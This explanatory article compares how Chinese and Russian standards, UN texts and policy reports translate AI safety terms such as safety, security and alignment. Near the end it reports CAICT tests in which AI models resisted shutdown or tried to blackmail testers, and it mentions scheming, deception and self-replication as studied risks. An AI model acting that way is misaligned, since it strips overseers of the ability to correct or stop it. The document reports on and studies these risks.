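# How AI safety terms are translated and changed in Chinese and Russian research and policy

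## The English terms and the routes by which they reach Chinese and Russian readers

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. People work on it in many countries, but most of its vocabulary is English. Chinese and Russian writers have had to find their own words for terms such as "alignment" and "red-teaming", and a word that looks equivalent may be defined differently or used for a different kind of work. These differences matter to anyone who reads a Chinese standard or a Russian strategy in translation, and to governments that negotiate about AI in more than one language.

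### The English terms

English speakers in AI now use "safety" and "security" side by side, but the terms come from separate communities. "Safety" comes from the engineering discipline behind standards for cars, industrial machinery and medical devices. It means freedom from intolerable harm that a system might cause, including harm nobody intended. "Security" comes from computer security and means protection of a system, its data and its users against deliberate attack or misuse. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao 2026), a proposal by a computer scientist at Wuhan University, traces the difference to the source of the danger. A safety engineer looks for faults, weak performance and foreseeable mistakes by users, while a security engineer must account for an attacker who has goals and learns.

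"Robustness" is a machine-learning term for a model's ability to keep performing correctly when chance or an attacker disturbs its inputs. "Alignment" means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. The term spread among researchers and amateurs who discussed the dangers of advanced AI on forums such as LessWrong, years before large companies set up alignment teams. "Loss of control" comes from the same discussions. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a review of the science for governments, describes it as a hypothetical future situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Policy writers added "trustworthy AI", meaning AI with properties such as reliability, transparency and fairness that justify relying on it.

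Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. The term comes from the military, but accounts of its origin differ. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, start with a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, credit the US military with the term and say that red stood for the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in Cold War exercises. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams to test classified computer systems. AI developers widely adopted the practice after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The following summer, more than 2,000 volunteers at the hacking conference DEF CON tried to make large language models give harmful answers.

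Majumdar and colleagues object that red-teaming began as a way to question a plan before anyone had built anything, whereas AI companies mostly use it to look for flaws in finished models. A Chinese or Russian translator who first encountered the word in 2023 would probably have learned this narrower sense. Some apparent changes in translation may therefore have already happened in English.

### Organisations

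A small number of organisations write, test or explain much of what Chinese and Russian readers see under these headings.

| Organisation | What it is |
|---|---|
| TC260 | China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, which also writes AI safety standards |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | The regulator that leads on binding rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI |
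| CAICT | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry that tests AI models |
| Shanghai AI Lab | A state-backed laboratory and one of China's most active in AI safety research |
| Concordia AI | A Beijing social enterprise for AI safety and governance |
| ISP RAS | The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, the centre of Russian work on "trusted AI" |
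| FSTEC | The Russian federal service that sets and checks technical requirements for protecting information |
| AIRI | The Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Moscow, whose researchers publish at international machine-learning conferences |
| Sber | Russia's largest bank, under state control, which develops its own AI models |

Some of them also explain their own country's AI policy to foreigners. Concordia AI's English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered the third version of TC260's safety framework in September 2026. *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?* (2025), by Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, who all work for Sber, surveys Russian AI rules in English. English readers therefore often read about Chinese and Russian policy in wording that an interested party has chosen.

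### Routes into the two languages

Many Chinese specialists read the English terms directly, without waiting for a translation. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay on three senior researchers, Chinese researchers, especially younger ones, follow English debates on X and other international platforms. As evidence, the essay cites a 2021 paper by Huang Tiejun, of Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and six co-authors, which sorts the risks of very advanced AI into models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable "consciousness". This scheme roughly follows an earlier English one that divides the field into assurance, robustness and specification. Chinese groups also produce their own research. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by Concordia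 AI, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models, a substantial portion of them from 11 research groups.

Translated books and posts reach people outside that circle. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the case for worrying about advanced AI to a general audience. It came out in Chinese in 2015 and in Russian in 2016. Volunteers have also translated LessWrong essays into Russian. In the other direction, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding publishes English versions of Chinese writing on AI in the newsletter ChinAI, including a 2025 CAICT research report (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*).

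International standards take a slower and more formal path. An international body agrees on a text in English, after a "mirror committee" of national experts has commented and voted on it. The national standards agency may then issue a version in its own language under its own number. Zhao lists several Chinese examples, including GB/T 20438, which corresponds to IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, and GB/T 34590, which corresponds to ISO 26262, for road vehicles. Words in these titles are hard to change, and even Zhao, who wants to reform Chinese usage, leaves the names of existing standards and laws alone. The titles do not always match across languages. Three Chinese standards for vehicle electronics have "cybersecurity" in their English titles and 信息安全, literally "information security", in their Chinese ones.

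Both countries have belonged to SC 42, the main international committee for AI standards, from the beginning. Its parent committee decided to create it at a meeting in Vladivostok in October 2017, and it first met in Beijing the following April. Russia set up a mirror committee in July 2019. According to the slides from that committee's first meeting, ТК164 (2019), the Russian counterpart to SC 42's working group on "Trustworthiness" was to be a group on "Quality of AI systems" (Качество систем ИИ). Neznamov and colleagues report that the December 2023 version of the Russian standards programme covers 131 AI standards.

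Researchers and officials meet at conferences. The main one in China is the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 meeting describes it as a hub for workshops and policy dialogues. That year the China AI Safety and Development Association, a new body for dealing with foreign counterparts, hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety. President Xi Jinping attended the conference for the first time in July 2026. The programme for Concordia AI's forum there listed Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. Russia's nearest equivalent is AI Journey, which Sber organises. After the 2021 and 2023 conferences, the Russian president issued formal instructions to the government, including to settle who is liable for harm that AI causes.

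Government documents have the most authority but the fewest readers. In February 2025, the British government added official summaries in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which it had published. The United Nations also issues its resolutions in Chinese and Russian, so its translators had to find a separate word for each adjective in "safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems", a phrase from the title of a March 2024 General Assembly resolution. Chinese documents also cite foreign AI policy. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk, Ng of Concordia AI points to the official study materials for a major Communist Party meeting that July. The materials, whose editors included President Xi, refer approvingly to the European Union's AI legislation, the international AI safety summits and some American safety standards.

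### Choices open to a translator

A translator who meets a new English term can copy its sound, translate it literally, use a native term that already exists, or leave the English as it stands. The 2019 slides of ТК164 contain all of these:

- Copying the sound gives a loanword. "Robustness" becomes робастность (*robastnost*).
- A literal translation rebuilds the meaning from native parts. "Adversarial attacks" become «состязательные» атаки (*sostyazatelnye ataki*), from the Russian word for a contest. The quotation marks are in the original and suggest that the phrase was still unfamiliar.
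- For a planned standard on how well neural networks withstand such attacks, the committee used an existing native term, устойчивость (*ustoichivost*), an ordinary word for stability or resistance. The international report listed beside it has "robustness" in its title.
- A diagram of what makes people trust AI keeps its labels in English, among them "Fairness" and "Robustness".

One committee therefore had three ways to write "robustness" at a single meeting. Writers also combine the methods. In the Chinese summary of their report, Bengio and colleagues use 对抗训练 for "adversarial training" and add the English in brackets. Zhao translates "AI assurance" as 人工智能保障. The term refers to the work of building and checking the argument that an AI system deserves trust. Zhao calls the translation provisional and keeps the English where needed, because China's national standard for AI terminology has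 no settled equivalent.

An existing native term is easier for outsiders to read than a loanword, but it keeps its old meaning and can mislead them in a way that an unfamiliar loanword does not. This happened in the Chinese summary of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the May 2024 interim version of the same report. The report covers "general-purpose AI", meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, such as today's chatbots. The summary translates this as 通用人工智能, which Chinese readers know as the term for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that equals people at almost everything. The summary defines the term, so a careful reader could work out what it meant, but someone who read only the headings would find a warning that artificial general intelligence poses serious risks to the public. The 2025 translation uses 通用型人工智能, which adds a character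 meaning "type", although the older form remains in a few sentences.

### Comparing a term across languages

Three questions apply to every term: which word Chinese or Russian writers use, whether a reader of that word would recover the English definition, and whether the same practice follows from it. A dictionary can often answer the first question, but the second takes more work. In 2019 ТК164 listed "risks of loss of control" (риски утраты контроля) among its examples of AI risks without explaining the phrase, and a Russian engineer could as easily have taken it to mean an operator losing contact with a drone as an AI system escaping human authority. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, divides AI risks into 滥用 and 误用. Logogram translates these as "misuse" and "accidents", but 误用 literally means "mistaken use", which implies a user who made the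 mistake, while an accident in the English sense doesn't require one.

Even when a term and its definition match across languages, the corresponding practice may be missing. In February 2024, TC260 advised generative AI providers to pay close attention to long-term risks such as deception and self-replication, but Ng noted later that year that concrete requirements to test for these risks were still lacking.

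A missing word does not show that the idea is missing. Zhao insists that Chinese researchers know well that safety and security differ, though one Chinese word, 安全 (*anquan*), covers both. In Zhao's account, they lack an easy and lasting way to record the difference, so each author has to explain it afresh and it rarely reaches titles, course outlines or review checklists. In their 2021 paper, Huang and colleagues warn of "consciousness" that evades human control. Logogram recognises in this warning ideas that English speakers call situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) and scheming (hiding its aims from its overseers). Those English labels became common only after 2021, so the Chinese authors were hardly behind. But they also used "consciousness" for the way people learn from few examples, which makes the paper harder to follow than if they had used separate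 words.

The choice of term also depends on who is writing and for whom. A machine-learning researcher who publishes in English has good reason to use the standard English term, whatever colleagues say at home, because foreign reviewers and readers need to recognise the topic. An official who drafts a rule in Chinese or Russian has to fit it to existing laws and to the ministries that will enforce it. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against treating researchers and officials as one group. It quotes the analyst Scott Singer on "a surprising consensus" about safeguards among leading developers in China and the United States, but replies that the Communist Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists and shape what the state means by safety. So while an English paper from Shanghai AI Lab is good evidence of what its researchers work on, it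 is weak evidence of how a Chinese regulator would interpret a clause in a rule.

Logogram cautions that prominent Chinese scientists avoid contradicting Party guidelines in public and sometimes repeat a message they have been told to promote, but finds that they have considerable freedom to express their own views on questions the leadership has not yet settled. Most of the statements in the essay come from speeches and articles in Chinese, many of them only for domestic audiences, so they were probably not meant to reassure foreigners.

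English texts by Russian authors need similar care. Neznamov and two colleagues, all specialists at Sber, list "trustworthy AI" among the definitions that Russia added to its national AI strategy in February 2024. The Russian term is доверенный ИИ, or "trusted AI", and they consider "trustworthy AI" its nearest English equivalent. Readers have to check the Russian text to establish whether its definition matches that of the English term.

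## Safety and security as one word in Chinese and Russian

Chinese uses 安全 (*anquan*) for both "safety" and "security", and Russian uses безопасность (*bezopasnost*), literally "absence of danger", for both. In Chinese, a seat belt is a 安全带 and the UN Security Council is the 安全理事会. In Russian, the same noun appears in "fire safety" (пожарная безопасность) and "Security Council" (Совет Безопасности). Context usually shows which meaning applies in conversation, but the word is harder to interpret in texts that cover both safety and security, such as a review of a self-driving car or an international resolution on AI.

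### Defining the distinction

In engineering, safety means freedom from intolerable harm. This sense follows ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of standards, which treats risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO/IEC 27000 defines information security as preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so that outsiders cannot read it, alter it or cut off access to it.

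Zhao's 2026 paper, which proposes separate Chinese words for safety and security, also uses a shorter version of the distinction from Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). There, safety concerns harm a system may do to its environment, and security concerns harm the environment may do to the system. A robot arm that hits a worker is a safety problem, and a thief who copies the robot's software is a security problem.

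Zhao concedes that this is not a complete definition. It sorts harms by their direction, whereas engineers often sort them by whether anyone intended them. The two methods usually agree, but not always:

| Case | Sorted by direction | Sorted by intent |
|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car misreads a sign and hits a pedestrian | Safety | Safety |
| A hacker steals an AI model | Security | Security |
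| Someone uses a chatbot to help make a biological weapon | Safety | Security |
| A flood destroys a data centre | Security | Not security, since nobody attacked |

The chatbot case matters most for AI, and specialists classify it differently. Bloomfield and Rushby want "safety" to include harm to the environment that rogue users initiate. Zhao lists misuse among the sources of security risk, but puts "foreseeable misuse" under safety. The Chinese version of Zhao's paper is clearer because it uses 误用 (mistaken use) under safety and 滥用 (abuse) under security, while the English version uses "misuse" for both.

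### Compounds and near-synonyms

Both languages narrow the shared word by adding words in front of it. In Chinese, 功能安全 is "functional safety", the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. 信息安全 is "information security" and 网络安全 is "cybersecurity". 预期功能安全 covers dangers from a system that has no fault but performs too poorly for its task, such as a car camera that works poorly in fog. In Russian, функциональная безопасность is "functional safety", as in the Russian title of IEC 61508, and информационная безопасность is "information security".

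These compounds work well within one specialism, but Zhao complains that Chinese has no clean term for safety or security in general. 功能安全 is too narrow for safety because it doesn't cover a camera that can't see in fog. Information security and cybersecurity don't cover all of security either, since they don't obviously include guarding a building or checking a supplier. "AI safety" and "AI security" are therefore both translated as 人工智能安全. Translators into English face the reverse problem. In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding writes "safety/security" when translating a CAICT report, which is accurate but leaves readers to work out which one a passage is about.

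Russian translators can also use защищённость (*zashchishchyonnost*), "the state of being protected", for "security" when they have already used безопасность for "safety". This separates the ideas only partly, because Russian officials use защищённость to define безопасность. The 2016 Information Security Doctrine defines информационная безопасность as a state of защищённость against information threats at home and abroad. A Russian reader who sees both words together can tell that the author means two things, but may not connect защищённость with computer security.

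### Zhao's argument

Zhao's main concern is with assurance cases, the structured arguments that people build and check in AI assurance. An assurance case makes claims, gives evidence for them and considers "defeaters", meaning facts that would overturn a claim. The argument for a separate Chinese word runs as follows:

1. Safety and security claims need different evidence. Engineers support a safety claim with an analysis of hazards and with failure rates. For a security claim they need a threat model, which describes who might attack and how, and tests of the defences.
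2. Reviewers can challenge a claim properly only if they know what kind of risk it concerns.
3. When a document calls both kinds 安全主张 ("*anquan* claims"), reviewers have to infer the kind of risk from context.
4. Context can clear up a single conversation, but organisations that rely on forms and databases tend to overlook distinctions that these do not record.
5. Chinese technical writing therefore needs a stable word for security alone.

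Zhao illustrates this with a self-driving car. The manufacturer claims that the car has a safeguard for every hazardous situation its engineers have identified. The car receives software updates over the air and checks each one's digital signature to confirm that it is genuine. An attacker bypasses this check and installs an update that changes a threshold in the car's perception system, which might, for example, make the car slower to recognise a pedestrian. The engineers' list of hazards may have been complete and every safeguard may have worked in testing, but the car now runs different software from what they tested, so the safety claim no longer holds because of a security failure.

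To restore the claim, the manufacturer would need a threat model, evidence that the signature check resists attack, and controls on its software suppliers. Zhao argues that if the review papers call the whole matter a 安全问题 ("*anquan* problem"), reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis was thorough enough. They could still ask about the missing security evidence, but the wording makes this less likely.

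Few engineers would dispute that the two kinds of claim need different evidence, but it is harder to show that the shared word causes reviewers to miss some of it. Zhao's car is hypothetical, and the paper cites no Chinese review that missed evidence for this reason. Car engineers also already have the terms 功能安全 (functional safety) and 信息安全 (information security), so a review form with a line for each would remind reviewers to check both without any new vocabulary. The argument is stronger for general-purpose AI, where people discuss "AI safety" as a whole and have no established compounds to separate the two meanings. It also applies to writing about how the two fields interact, since "security affects the safety argument" becomes 安全影响安全论证, which uses 安全 for both security and safety.

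### The proposal and three objections

Zhao would keep 安全 for safety and translate security as 安保 (*anbao*), or 安保性 for the property. Chinese speakers already use 安保 for the protection of people and premises. Zhao's example is a joint mechanism that the Chinese embassy in Peru set up with the Peruvian police and an association of Chinese companies. Zhao rejects 安防, which suggests burglar alarms and surveillance cameras, and 保密性, which means only confidentiality. "AI security" would become 人工智能安保. Writers would add a note such as "信息安全 (in this article 信息安保)" when they first mention an official name that contains the old term.

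Zhao thinks the most serious of three objections is that nobody can now change established usage, because the old terms are in laws, textbooks, professional qualifications and the names of academic fields. Zhao answers that new papers, courses and glossaries can adopt the new word first, and that it will spread if it saves people effort and disappear otherwise. This plan is reasonable for academic writing, but it leaves out the laws and standards that foreign governments most need to interpret. It would also give information security two Chinese names for some years, so anyone searching the literature would have to try both.

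Another objection is that 安保 does not sound like a computing term. Zhao replies that "firewall" came from construction and "sandbox" from children's play, and that attacks on cars and power grids no longer concern only computer departments. This reply is convincing, since technical words often lose their older associations once specialists use them every day.

The remaining objection is that safety and security are too closely connected to separate. Zhao compares them to causes, symptoms and treatments in medicine, which doctors need to tell apart even though they affect one another. The comparison justifies distinguishing the two concepts, but it does less to show that each needs its own one-word name, because an author can instead add the English term in brackets or say whether the danger is an accident or an attack.

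### The case for one word

The connection between safety and security gives some support to using one word for both. A cyberattack can disable a train's brakes or make a medical device give the wrong dose. Safety features can also create openings for attackers, as when engineers add an emergency password or a remote diagnosis channel. Using a single word at least doesn't encourage safety teams to see attacks as another department's responsibility.

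English speakers have had two words for decades and have run into the same problem. Zhao cites work by Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly, who found that safety and security specialists have trouble coordinating partly because their processes, language and professional outlook differ. Other researchers promoted the slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe", and official British guidance now warns that a safety case is incomplete unless it considers security. Johnson and Kelly proposed keeping the two kinds of work separate but arranging regular exchanges of information between them. Separate words would fit that arrangement, but the English experience suggests that they are not enough to bring it about.

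English usage in AI is also less settled than Zhao's proposal implies. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that AI researchers, unlike engineers of aircraft or nuclear plants, use "safety" to cover a wide range of harms. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 experts and leaders in industry and government, lists harmonised terminology among the priorities for the field of AI security.

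On 14 February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Zhao opens the paper with this decision as proof that the English words are not interchangeable. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and put more emphasis on national security and crime. A ministerial letter on the UK Parliament website (2025) mentioned chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech.

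Kyle (2025), the UK technology secretary at the time, told Parliament that the AI Security Institute's new name reflected priorities on which the team had "always focused". Outside accounts disagree about what changed. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* treats safety as the wider term, one that includes protection against cyberattacks, which would mean the institute's remit shrank. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes a broader mandate covering both safety and security. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, writes that the original Safety Institute "aimed to tackle security risks", including loss of control of a superintelligent AI.

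A translator who used 安全 or безопасность throughout would give the institute the same name before and after February 2025, so Chinese and Russian readers would miss a political signal that English readers noticed at once. They would lose less information about the institute's work, because English readers disagreed about how that work had changed.

### The UN resolution in three languages

The UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems without a vote on 21 March 2024. The table compares the English draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), with the official Chinese and Russian versions, *抓住安全、可靠和值得信赖的人工智能系统带来的机遇，促进可持续发展* (2024) and *Использование возможностей безопасных, защищенных и надежных систем искусственного интеллекта* (2024).

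| English | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 安全 | безопасные |
| secure | 可靠 ("reliable") | защищённые ("protected") |
| trustworthy | 值得信赖 ("worthy of trust") | надёжные ("reliable") |
| reliable (in the definition) | 可靠 | надёжные |
| security (of AI systems) | 安全 | безопасность |

The Chinese phrase therefore means "safe, reliable and worthy of trust", and the Russian one means "safe, protected and reliable". The Chinese phrase has no separate adjective for protection against attackers, although a reader may take 安全 to include it. The Russian phrase has one, but its word for "trustworthy" means only "reliable". A system can be reliable without deserving trust, for example if it performs consistently but hides how it uses personal data. The translators did not choose доверенный, from the Russian term for "trusted AI", which Russian specialists often use for systems with assured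 security.

The translations of "safe, secure and trustworthy" affect how other parts of the resolution read. The resolution defines such systems as "reliable", among other things, but in Chinese and Russian the word for "reliable" is already in the phrase being defined. A later clause calls for investment in "physical security" and the security of AI systems. Both translations use the ordinary noun there, 安全 or безопасность, so their readers would not see the link between "security" and "secure" in the English. The Russian text also translates "safeguards" as меры безопасности ("safety measures" or "security measures"), even in a clause about respecting copyright. The Chinese text uses 保障措施, which has no such link to safety or security.

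These differences matter little in practice because the English resolution doesn't define "secure" separately either. It gives one list of properties for the whole phrase, which includes respect for human rights and privacy but not resistance to attack. The differences would matter more in an agreement that required states to test a system's safety and security separately, since states could not tell from the Chinese version of this phrase what the second test was for.

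The resolution also contains a sentence that keeps the distinction between safety and security in translation. It warns that badly designed or malicious AI could increase the risk of accidents and of threats from "malicious actors". The Chinese text uses 事故 and 恶意行为者, and the Russian uses аварии and злоумышленники, which are ordinary equivalents. These terms were easy to translate because they name sources of danger rather than the desired properties, safety and security.

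### The two names of China's AI safety association

The China AI Safety and Development Association presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. Its Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name lists safety before development, omits "research" and replaces "network" with "association".

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) suggests that the association's name puts development first in Chinese and safety first in English because the two versions address different audiences. Chinese AI policy calls for equal emphasis on development and 安全, and the Chinese name follows the order of that formula. Foreign safety institutes are more likely to respond to a body that puts safety first. In September 2024, Zeng Yi of the Chinese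 Academy of Sciences showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" in a talk at the United Nations. By the association's launch in Paris in February 2025, the English name put safety first, which suggests that the order was a deliberate choice rather than a translator's habit.

Singer and colleagues propose a more practical reason for the change from "network" to "association". The institutes of several countries already belonged to an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and a Chinese "network" would have been easy to confuse with it. The English name was not entirely fixed at first. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, called the body a "Network" in an English article about the launch. "Network" also describes the body better, because it links existing universities and research centres. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no dedicated staff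 or budget and did not test models itself. Assuming that the body is equivalent to the British institute would mislead an English reader more than the word "association" would.

The bilingual document from the launch shows similar adjustments. The English version describes countries' willingness to cooperate on "AI safety and governance", while the Chinese has 人工智能发展和安全治理, "AI development and safety governance", so the English again omits development. The document also translates 安全、可控、可靠 as "safe, controllable, and reliable", giving 可靠 its usual meaning rather than the "secure" of the UN resolution. In a single paragraph on technical cooperation, 安全 becomes "safety" when the subject is improving AI systems and "security" when it is international research networks. The Chinese doesn't mark a change of topic, but an English reader could easily conclude that the association was proposing two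 separate programmes.

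## What Chinese official documents count as AI safety

Because 安全 can mean either safety or security, the title of a Chinese document doesn't show which harms it is meant to prevent. The list of risks inside is a better guide. TC260 has produced the two most important documents, a broad voluntary framework and a narrower national standard that the regulator uses when deciding whether a chatbot may launch. The framework includes catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps terrorists make weapons of mass destruction or that escapes human control. The standard doesn't mention these risks, and its list starts with threats to the political order.

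### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) names 26 risks, half "inherent" in the technology and half arising from its use. Many are also standard topics abroad, including biased outputs, stolen models, leaked personal data and deepfakes that fool facial recognition. Others reflect the Chinese government's own worries. In an entry on supply chains, the framework warns that "certain countries" may use export restrictions to cut off chips and software, evidently a reference to American policy. An entry on content lists "ideological security" alongside the safety of people's lives and property. The framework also warns that AI may disturb the traditional social order by changing views on employment, fertility and education.

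Two of the 26 risks are catastrophic. One is that AI will make it much easier for non-experts to design and acquire nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the other is that AI will become uncontrollable.

Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European office that follows Chinese standards, this version adds a category of "derivative" risks to society and the environment, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies. It also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely.

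Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and find three main changes:

- The framework discusses models that anyone can download and modify. It warns that criminals could use them to train "malicious models", but its only remedy is to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another.
- It states plainly that demand for traditional labour will fall, where version 1.0 had only hinted at this.
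- It says more about catastrophic risks. It explains that extremist groups could obtain weapons knowledge through AI systems that look up documents, and it proposes emergency shut-off mechanisms in case people lose control of an AI system.

One recommendation that Sheehan and Singer cite, to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training sets, was already in version 1.0 in almost the same words.

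Both authors, who work at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, stress that the framework is guidance, not regulation, but they take it seriously as a sign of future rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China guided the work, companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed, and TC260 had already turned part of version 1.0 into standards for labelling AI-generated content.

### The national standard for generative AI services

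The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. TC260 proposed it, and the state market regulator (SAMR) and standards administration (SAC) issued it as *Cybersecurity Technology - Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). GB/T marks a recommended standard, so it isn't a law in itself. It has force because a company has to file a public chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration before launch, and the standard supports the tests for filing.

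An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

1. Eight violations of "socialist core values", starting with incitement to subvert state power. The group also includes harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information.
2. Nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, region, gender or health.
3. Five commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property and disclosing trade secrets.
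4. Seven violations of other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy.
5. Two failures of quality, inaccurate and unreliable content, which matter when AI gives medical or financial information or runs critical infrastructure.

The table sorts the entries in version 1.0 of the framework and in the standard by main subject. The sorting is approximate because some entries mix subjects. For example, one entry in the framework covers both illegal content in training data and attackers who poison the data.

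| Main subject | Framework 1.0 | National standard |
|---|---|---|
| Political and content control | 3 | 8 |
| Privacy and cybersecurity | 9 | 2 |
| Social harm, including discrimination | 7 | 14 |
| Catastrophic risk | 2 | 0 |
| Other (reliability, supply chains, commercial wrongs) | 5 | 7 |
| **Total** | **26** | **31** |

The standard gives more weight to both politics and cybersecurity than one would conclude from the numbers alone. Providers need a filtering library of at least 10,000 keywords, which has to cover only the first two groups, with at least 200 keywords for each political risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The body of the standard also requires providers to check models for backdoors, watch for malicious inputs and keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users.

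A provider may not use a data source if more than 5 percent of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy" information, which mainly means the first four groups. At least 90 percent of sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks.

The standard has two English titles, which translate 安全 differently. Its Chinese drafters used "security". Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, chose "safety" because they judged that the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse. Neither word would lead an English reader to expect the first item on the list, which covers chatbot output such as criticism of one-party rule, because such criticism is neither an accident in the engineering sense nor an attack on the chatbot.

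The standard's scope partly explains what is missing. According to its introduction, the standard mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society, and its appendix covers only training data and generated content. An AI system that escapes human control would not fit in that appendix. The scope is a weaker explanation for the omission of weapons, since instructions for making a nerve agent are also generated content. Providers might have to block such instructions under the entries on terrorism or on content that other laws prohibit, but no entry mentions them. Seven months earlier, TC260's own framework had recommended removing weapons data from training sets. The 31 risks also omit deception and self-replication, which TC260 had raised in its February 2024 advice to providers.

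### The official reasoning

Chinese officials present political security and protecting the public as goals of the same policy. The framework's first principle is to encourage innovation and to act on risks that "threaten national security, harm the public interest", or infringe the rights of individuals. Elsewhere the framework calls for "equal emphasis on development and security" and makes preventing safety risks both its starting point and its ultimate goal.

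CAICT's *AI Safety Governance Research Report (2025)*, published in January 2026, makes the economic argument for safety. It says that data leaks, biased algorithms, false outputs and emotional dependence on chatbots have grown worse as AI has spread, and now seriously hold back the technology's benefits. It argues that safety measures help development because businesses will not adopt systems they cannot trust. CAICT compares development to a flywheel that needs a "safety core", and calls for a "dynamic" view of safety because present knowledge covers only current technology and risks that have already appeared.

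The official case for international work is similar. In the announcement of version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an official hopes for cross-border governance and for all countries to share in the results of AI development. On this view, a country's lack of access to AI belongs in the same discussion as the harm AI causes.

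This reasoning is consistent, but it does not settle what officials should do when the protected interests conflict. A rule against harming the national image may protect the state but keep accurate information from a citizen who wants it. The standard resolves many such cases in advance by making the political content a violation.

### CAICT's ranking of loss of control

CAICT wrote a separate 58-page report in November 2025 that ranks risks by how urgently they need attention. According to *AI Safety in China*, the ranking depends on the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology.

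| Priority | Risks | CAICT's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High | Harms that already occur in current systems | Severe and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Less severe, but likely, with mature technology |
| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Extremely severe, but unlikely in the near term, with immature technology |
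| Low | Risks from applications still at the proof-of-concept stage, among others | Limited or no threat so far |

Loss of control therefore ranks below a chatbot's leak of customer data, but CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation as AI becomes more capable.

The method almost guarantees this result. A danger from a technology that does not yet exist scores low on both near-term likelihood and maturity, so the same fact counts against it twice. Someone who gave more weight to severity, or expected faster progress, could use the same three variables and rank loss of control near the top. CAICT's January report also gives reason to doubt the likelihood scores. It says that the probability of events such as the use of AI for biological and chemical weapons is hard to calculate. Elsewhere it describes tests in which American models resisted being shut down or tried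 to blackmail their testers, and treats these as signs that more capable models are becoming harder to control.

The November report doesn't discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks. *AI Safety in China* finds this surprising because CAICT's president had stressed those risks in public. CAICT focused its practical work on cybersecurity. It tested 15 downloadable coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), and rated nine of them medium risk and two high risk. Non-experts who asked the models for attack code got working code in 32.7 percent of attempts.

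The report notes that Chinese and foreign tests use similar methods but cover different topics. Foreign tests focus on risks from the most advanced models and on malicious intentions, while Chinese tests mostly check compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

CAICT's tests have been inconsistent in what they count as AI safety. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, tested for a model's appetite for power and its "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI. In 2025, CAICT published results only on false outputs and coding models. Benchmark 2.0, released in February 2026, restores the wider scope with tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But *AI Safety in China* notes that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these subjects.

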